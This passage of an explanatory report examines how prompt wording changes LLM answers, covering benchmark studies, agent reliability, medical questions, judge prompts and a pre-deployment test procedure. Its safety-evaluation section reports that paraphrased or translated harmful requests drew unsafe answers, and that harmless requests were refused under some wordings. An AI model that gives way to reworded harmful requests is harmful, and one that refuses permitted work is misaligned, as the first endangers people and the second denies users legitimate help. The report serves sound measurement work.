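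*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies ways to measure and reduce sensitivity in LLM judges, gives little support for a simpler method, demanding a strict output format. Across 50 judge prompts, agreement between different models (κ) rose by 0.076 for each step on a four-level scale of format strictness. It rose by only 0.005 among prompts written specifically to vary the phrases that demand a strict format, so other differences between the prompts probably caused most of the 0.076 increase.

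Results for hosted models can also go out of date without notice. Simpson and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same 58 insurance questions and prompt in March and April 2026, under the same model name. Its accuracy rose from 96.6% to 100%, a difference of only two answers that could be due to chance. But a provider can update a model without changing its name, so a customer who relies on a remedy would need to retest it from time to time.

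## What do the results say about reliability in real use?

Batch Calibration reduced the spread across formats on six of eight small models. A company can conclude from this that the method would give its own customers steadier answers only if the customers' prompts vary as the test formats did, their requests resemble questions with listed options, the company's model behaves like those tested, and a smaller spread means fewer surprises for each customer. Whether a result carries over to conditions outside the test is called its external validity.

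### From average accuracy to one user's question

Suppose a model scores 80% under two wordings. With the second wording, 10% of the questions change from right to wrong and another 10% change from wrong to right. (Numbers in this section are invented unless they cite a source.)

| | Right under wording 2 | Wrong under wording 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under wording 1 | 70% | 10% | 80% |
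| Wrong under wording 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Total | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The spread is zero, and a user who asks once has an 80% chance of a correct answer with either wording. But on a fifth of the questions, whether the answer is correct depends on the wording, and the user can't tell which questions those are. Half of the questions the model gets wrong with wording 1, it gets right with wording 2.

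A user who asks both ways learns a little more. If each question has two options, the two answers agree on 80% of the questions, and 87.5% of those shared answers are right. The answers differ on the other 20%, so the user at least knows to check those.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measured how common it is for a model to get a question right under some wordings and wrong under others. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from six benchmarks and kept the rewordings that other language models judged equivalent. They then tested about 20 models on each benchmark, typically with 7 to 10 wordings per question. The table shows the share of such questions for the median model.

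| Benchmark | Result depends on wording |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 55% |
| MMLU | 37% |
| GSM8K and MATH-500 (mathematics), BFCL (use of software tools) | 20–24% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 6% |

SimpleQA has a low share because the models failed most of its questions under every wording. These shares can only grow as researchers add wordings, so they don't give the chance that one rewording changes the result. The share was 27% in the hand-marked sample from *Flaw or Artifact?*, which used 12 templates.

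Faghih and colleagues also ran each wording several times on four models, which separates the effect of wording from the randomness between runs. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% when it was different. So wording accounted for about 60% of the disagreement between answers to differently worded questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers differed more across wordings than across repeated runs of the same wording.

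#### When a user can try again

Trying a second wording helps if someone can recognise a correct answer. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average accuracy across wordings. The share of questions answered correctly under all five wordings was 10.0 percentage points higher for Llama 3, but the share answered correctly under at least one of the five was 9.3 points higher for Llama 3.1. A programmer who runs tests on every answer could therefore prefer Llama 3.1, while Llama 3 would suit a system that passes answers on unchecked.

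Faghih and colleagues found that these two measures ranked the models in opposite orders for 53% of 118 pairs with nearly equal averages. Arithmetic partly explains this. With two wordings, the share right at least once and the share right both times add up to twice the average (90% + 70% = 2 × 80% in the example), so if two models have the same average, the one that scores higher on the first measure must score lower on the second. With five wordings, the average no longer fixes the sum, but a similar trade-off remains. Only 11 of the 118 pairs had gaps of more than 2 points on both measures.

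When nobody can check the answer, rewording the prompt may just let users choose the answer they want. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on the interpretation of legal texts and found that nine wordings of a question rarely all led to the same judgment. It warns of "prompt shopping", in which a person with an interest in the outcome rewords the question until the model gives a favorable answer.

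### From sampled formats to the prompts people write

Seleznyov and colleagues drew their formats at random from a grammar, so each possible layout was equally likely. Customers don't write that way. For a given request, the chance that a user gets a correct answer is:

R = Σ w(x) · P(correct | x)

Here x is one way of writing the request, and w(x) is how often users write it that way. A benchmark can estimate P(correct | x), but estimating w(x) requires data on how users write their requests.

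*Jackal* (2025) shows how much the weights can matter. The models had to turn English requests into queries for Jira, a project-tracking program. The table gives the average accuracy of all the models on 5,000 requests.

| Type of request | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Follows the query field by field | 89% |
| Long sentence with context | 74% |
| Short phrase | 26% |
| Paraphrase that avoids the query's field names and values | 17% |

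With all types weighted equally, the average is 52%. For a team that wrote 70% short phrases, 20% long sentences and 5% each of the other types, it would be 39%. A short phrase may leave out a condition that the query needs, so some of the difference between the types is not prompt sensitivity.

A company that doesn't know its weights can calculate R for several plausible sets and plan for the lowest result. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) proposes a cautious estimate of this kind. It suggests learning the weights from users' past edits, naturally occurring paraphrases of the same request, and requests people write under controlled conditions. It also warns that two prompts with similar vectors may not make the same request, so someone has to check.

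Language models wrote the rewordings in both *Jackal* and the study by Faghih and colleagues, so neither provides evidence from naturally occurring phrasing. Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that their rewordings are not a sample of what real users write. Real requests could be easier for models if most people use the common wording. They could also be harder, because they often combine several imperfections, and in *Brittlebench* combined changes hurt performance far more than single ones. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that users also reorder their conditions, add irrelevant details and correct themselves partway through a task.

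### From listed options to open-ended answers

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as writing code or stories and had a language model produce ten variants of each. Another model answered all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also tended to have steadier scores across their variants, and differences in steadiness accounted for 70% of the variation in the averages.

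Xie and colleagues call this relationship a scaling law, but simple arithmetic could produce much of it. If ten versions of an instruction score 90 and one scores 30, the low score reduces the average from 90 to 85 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 18. Some of their variants also deliberately added ambiguity or irrelevant text, so a different answer may have been reasonable.

Xie and colleagues' second experiment is more useful to a developer. Steady instructions tended to contain technical terms and specify exactly what to do, such as "Validate function parameters" instead of "Check the inputs". The researchers built a program that rewrites prompts this way, and it reduced the variation in code generation scores by 40.7% without lowering the average. However, the rewritten prompt may be narrower than the user intended. For example, a person who writes "Check the inputs" may mean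 the data, not the parameters.

### From single answers to agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, often with tools such as a browser or a database. Small effects of wording can build up over these steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 98% of the time, and any failure ruins the task, the agent succeeds 82% of the time. If a different wording lowers each step's success rate to 96%, the agent succeeds only 66% of the time. Real agents can sometimes detect and correct mistakes, which would make the loss smaller.

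In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 research assignments from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service cases from τ-bench. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction. The robustness score was the success rate with the paraphrases divided by the success rate with the original instructions, capped at 1.

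Most agents coped well with artificial faults, such as a tool that timed out, and with changes in data formats. Paraphrases affected some models much more than others, and the newest models generally did only modestly better than older ones. This is the closest evidence here to agents in current use, but it has two weaknesses. There are 26 customer-service cases, so each one is worth almost 4 points. The score also compares averages, so the model in the 80% example would get a perfect 1 even though the wording changes its result on a fifth of the tasks.

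Faghih and colleagues avoid the second problem in their tool-use results by comparing wordings request by request. GPT-5.4 mini and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B had nearly equal average success on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls the right function with the right inputs. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded under all five wordings of a request 9.6 points more often than Qwen, while Qwen succeeded under at least one wording 6.8 points more often. GPT-5.4 mini would therefore be the better choice for an agent that issues refunds without supervision.

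### Medical questions

Healthcare is an obvious place to worry about wording, but the main study here is weak. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, replaced medical terms with synonyms or rearranged sentences in 100 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical multiple-choice questions. The averages for the five models were:

| Share of responses (%) | Original | Synonyms | Rearranged |
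|---|---|---|---|
| Valid responses | 99.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
| Valid responses that followed the instructions | 98.4 | 95.6 | 93.2 |

Alkaeed's conclusion reports a fall in accuracy from 98–99% to 94–95%, but these figures appear to be rates of valid responses, and the paper says a valid response need not be medically correct. In one example, the diagnosis did change from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

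The rewording may also have changed the meaning of some questions. One listed synonym pair replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it. The models included GPT-3.5 and two BERT models, all much weaker than current ones. The study is therefore a reason to test medical systems for sensitivity to wording, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of the risk to patients.

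### Safety evaluations

A safety evaluation typically sends a model harmful requests and counts how often it complies. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 such requests, each in a standard form and four others, including a paraphrase and a translation. For each form, the average share of unsafe answers across the models was between 8% and 13%, and no single form had the highest share for every model.

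The results for individual requests were less steady. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests got a safe answer in the standard form and an unsafe one in at least one other form. Randomness between runs can't explain this, because repeating the standard form five times on the two models the researchers checked never turned a safe verdict into an unsafe one. The opposite error was about as common in a separate set of 250 harmless requests, where the models answered 6% to 18% in the standard form but refused them in another. As with spread, both percentages depend on how many forms the researchers tried.

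Changing an LLM judge's prompt can also change a safety verdict. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to 400 requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 different prompts, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

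Most of the variation came from requests involving copyright, where the share of answers judged harmful varied by 39.6 points. In the other six categories, including chemical and biological threats, it varied by at most 5.4. The definition of harm leaves open whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so the judge's verdict may depend on its prompt. Zhang had no human labels for the disputed answers, so nobody can tell which of the 12 prompts was the most accurate.

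### Does the test measure what its name promises?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. When changing the separator moves a model's score on a knowledge test by 20 points, the score partly reflects how well the model handles separators. Romanou and colleagues, citing Bean and colleagues (2025), write that benchmark developers often fail to check whether such effects undermine construct validity.

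Seleznyov and colleagues measured how much average accuracy changed across ten layouts on tasks with listed answers. "Robust to prompts" is a much broader claim than this test can support. A method could work perfectly on the test and still fail when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

Whether to improve a prompt before testing also depends on whether the score should describe a model's best performance or its typical performance. Improving the prompt until it works well shows what the model is capable of, but a company that wants to know what its customers will experience should test the model on their prompts as written.

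*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to match the prompt format and style of interaction to real use and to document every change to a prompt. Its advice on prompts does not cover reporting a score across several wordings. The guidance recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for judging risk. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity.

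In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary evaluation practices, and asked for comments (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft discusses sensitivity analyses and warns that changes in prompt format may cause variation that the statistical analysis doesn't cover. Drawing on the agent study by Rabanser and colleagues, Princeton asks NIST to go further and recommend that evaluators report how performance changes when they reword the inputs.

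### Steady answers and correct answers

For agents too, high consistency doesn't imply correctness. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency over repeated runs by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0, while an agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1.

Some changes of wording should change the answer. "Which planet is farther from the Sun?" differs from the earlier example by one word and has the opposite answer. "Cancel my order unless it has shipped" calls for a different action from "Cancel my order". A model that ignored these differences would do very well on a test that contains only equivalent prompts. Training a model to treat different wordings alike could make this mistake more common, so tests of such training should include prompts where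 a small difference changes the correct response.

### From the models tested to those in use

The 2025 ranking of remedies comes from small models, so it may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. Even changing a model's settings can affect which questions it answers reliably. Faghih and colleagues compared Qwen3 models on MMLU with and without reasoning mode. Turning it on lowered average accuracy by only 3.0 points, but the models answered 25% of the questions correctly under more wordings than before and 32% under fewer. The share they answered correctly under every wording fell by 10.9 points.

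A deployed product also includes a hidden instruction from the company, software that reads the answers, and often documents that a search program adds to the prompt. Any of these parts could make the product more or less sensitive than the model alone, so a developer should test the product itself. The International Network also points out that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

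### A test procedure before deployment

The following procedure suits a company that writes a fixed instruction and lets customers write the requests. The sample sizes and thresholds are examples.

1. **Collect the requests.** Take 400 real requests, or have future users write them. Write down the correct result for each. Set 100 aside for choosing a remedy and keep the other 300 for the final test, because a remedy will look better than it is on the requests used to choose it.

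2. **Find a second wording for each.** The best source is another customer who asked for the same thing, or the same customer's second attempt. Otherwise, describe the situation to someone and let them write the request without seeing the first version. Use a language model only to fill gaps. People should check that both versions ask for the same thing and that neither leaves out necessary information. Keep the typos.

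3. **Add 50 pairs that need different answers**, such as "Cancel my order" and "Cancel my order unless it has shipped".

4. **Run each of the two wordings twice.** For the final test, this takes 1,200 answers. Comparing two runs of the same wording shows how much the answers change by chance. If results differ between wordings no more often than between runs, the problem is randomness, and a remedy for prompt sensitivity won't solve it.

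5. **Measure correctness before consistency.** Report average accuracy, the share of requests with a correct result under both wordings, and the number of serious errors. Calculate accuracy separately for important groups, such as customers writing in a second language. People should mark a sample of the answers.

A company that can't afford the full test can run half of its requests in two wordings each, which takes the same number of runs as testing every request once. On five of their six benchmarks, this method let Faghih and colleagues estimate average accuracy across wordings about as precisely as ordinary accuracy.

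The first remedy to try is rewriting the company's own instruction so that it is specific, defines its terms and states the required form of the answer. This adds almost nothing to the cost of each request and works with models that return only text. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that it can help, although they tested it with one model and one judge. Batch Calibration is the next option if the product sorts requests into fixed classes of similar size and the model provides probabilities. If mistakes are expensive, the company can ask each question in several wordings and have a person review the cases where the answers disagree. Fine-tuning makes sense mainly for a company with many labelled examples and a stable task.

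**What counts as failure.** Set the limits before running the test, and make them stricter if no person reviews the output. As Rabanser and colleagues argue, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. For an unsupervised agent that changes customers' bookings, any of these results could count as failure:

- The agent makes a serious error, such as cancelling the wrong booking, under any wording.
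- It gets fewer than 95% of the requests right under both wordings.
- Accuracy for an important group of customers is more than 5 points below the average.
- It gives the same answer to both requests in more than one of the 50 pairs that need different answers.

Even if the agent passes with no serious errors in 300 requests, its true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1%, since an agent with that rate would make none in 300 requests about 5% of the time. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day could make 100 serious errors daily. The company should therefore begin with human review or a limit on what the agent can do, add real failures to the test set, and repeat the test whenever the model, the provider or the instruction changes.
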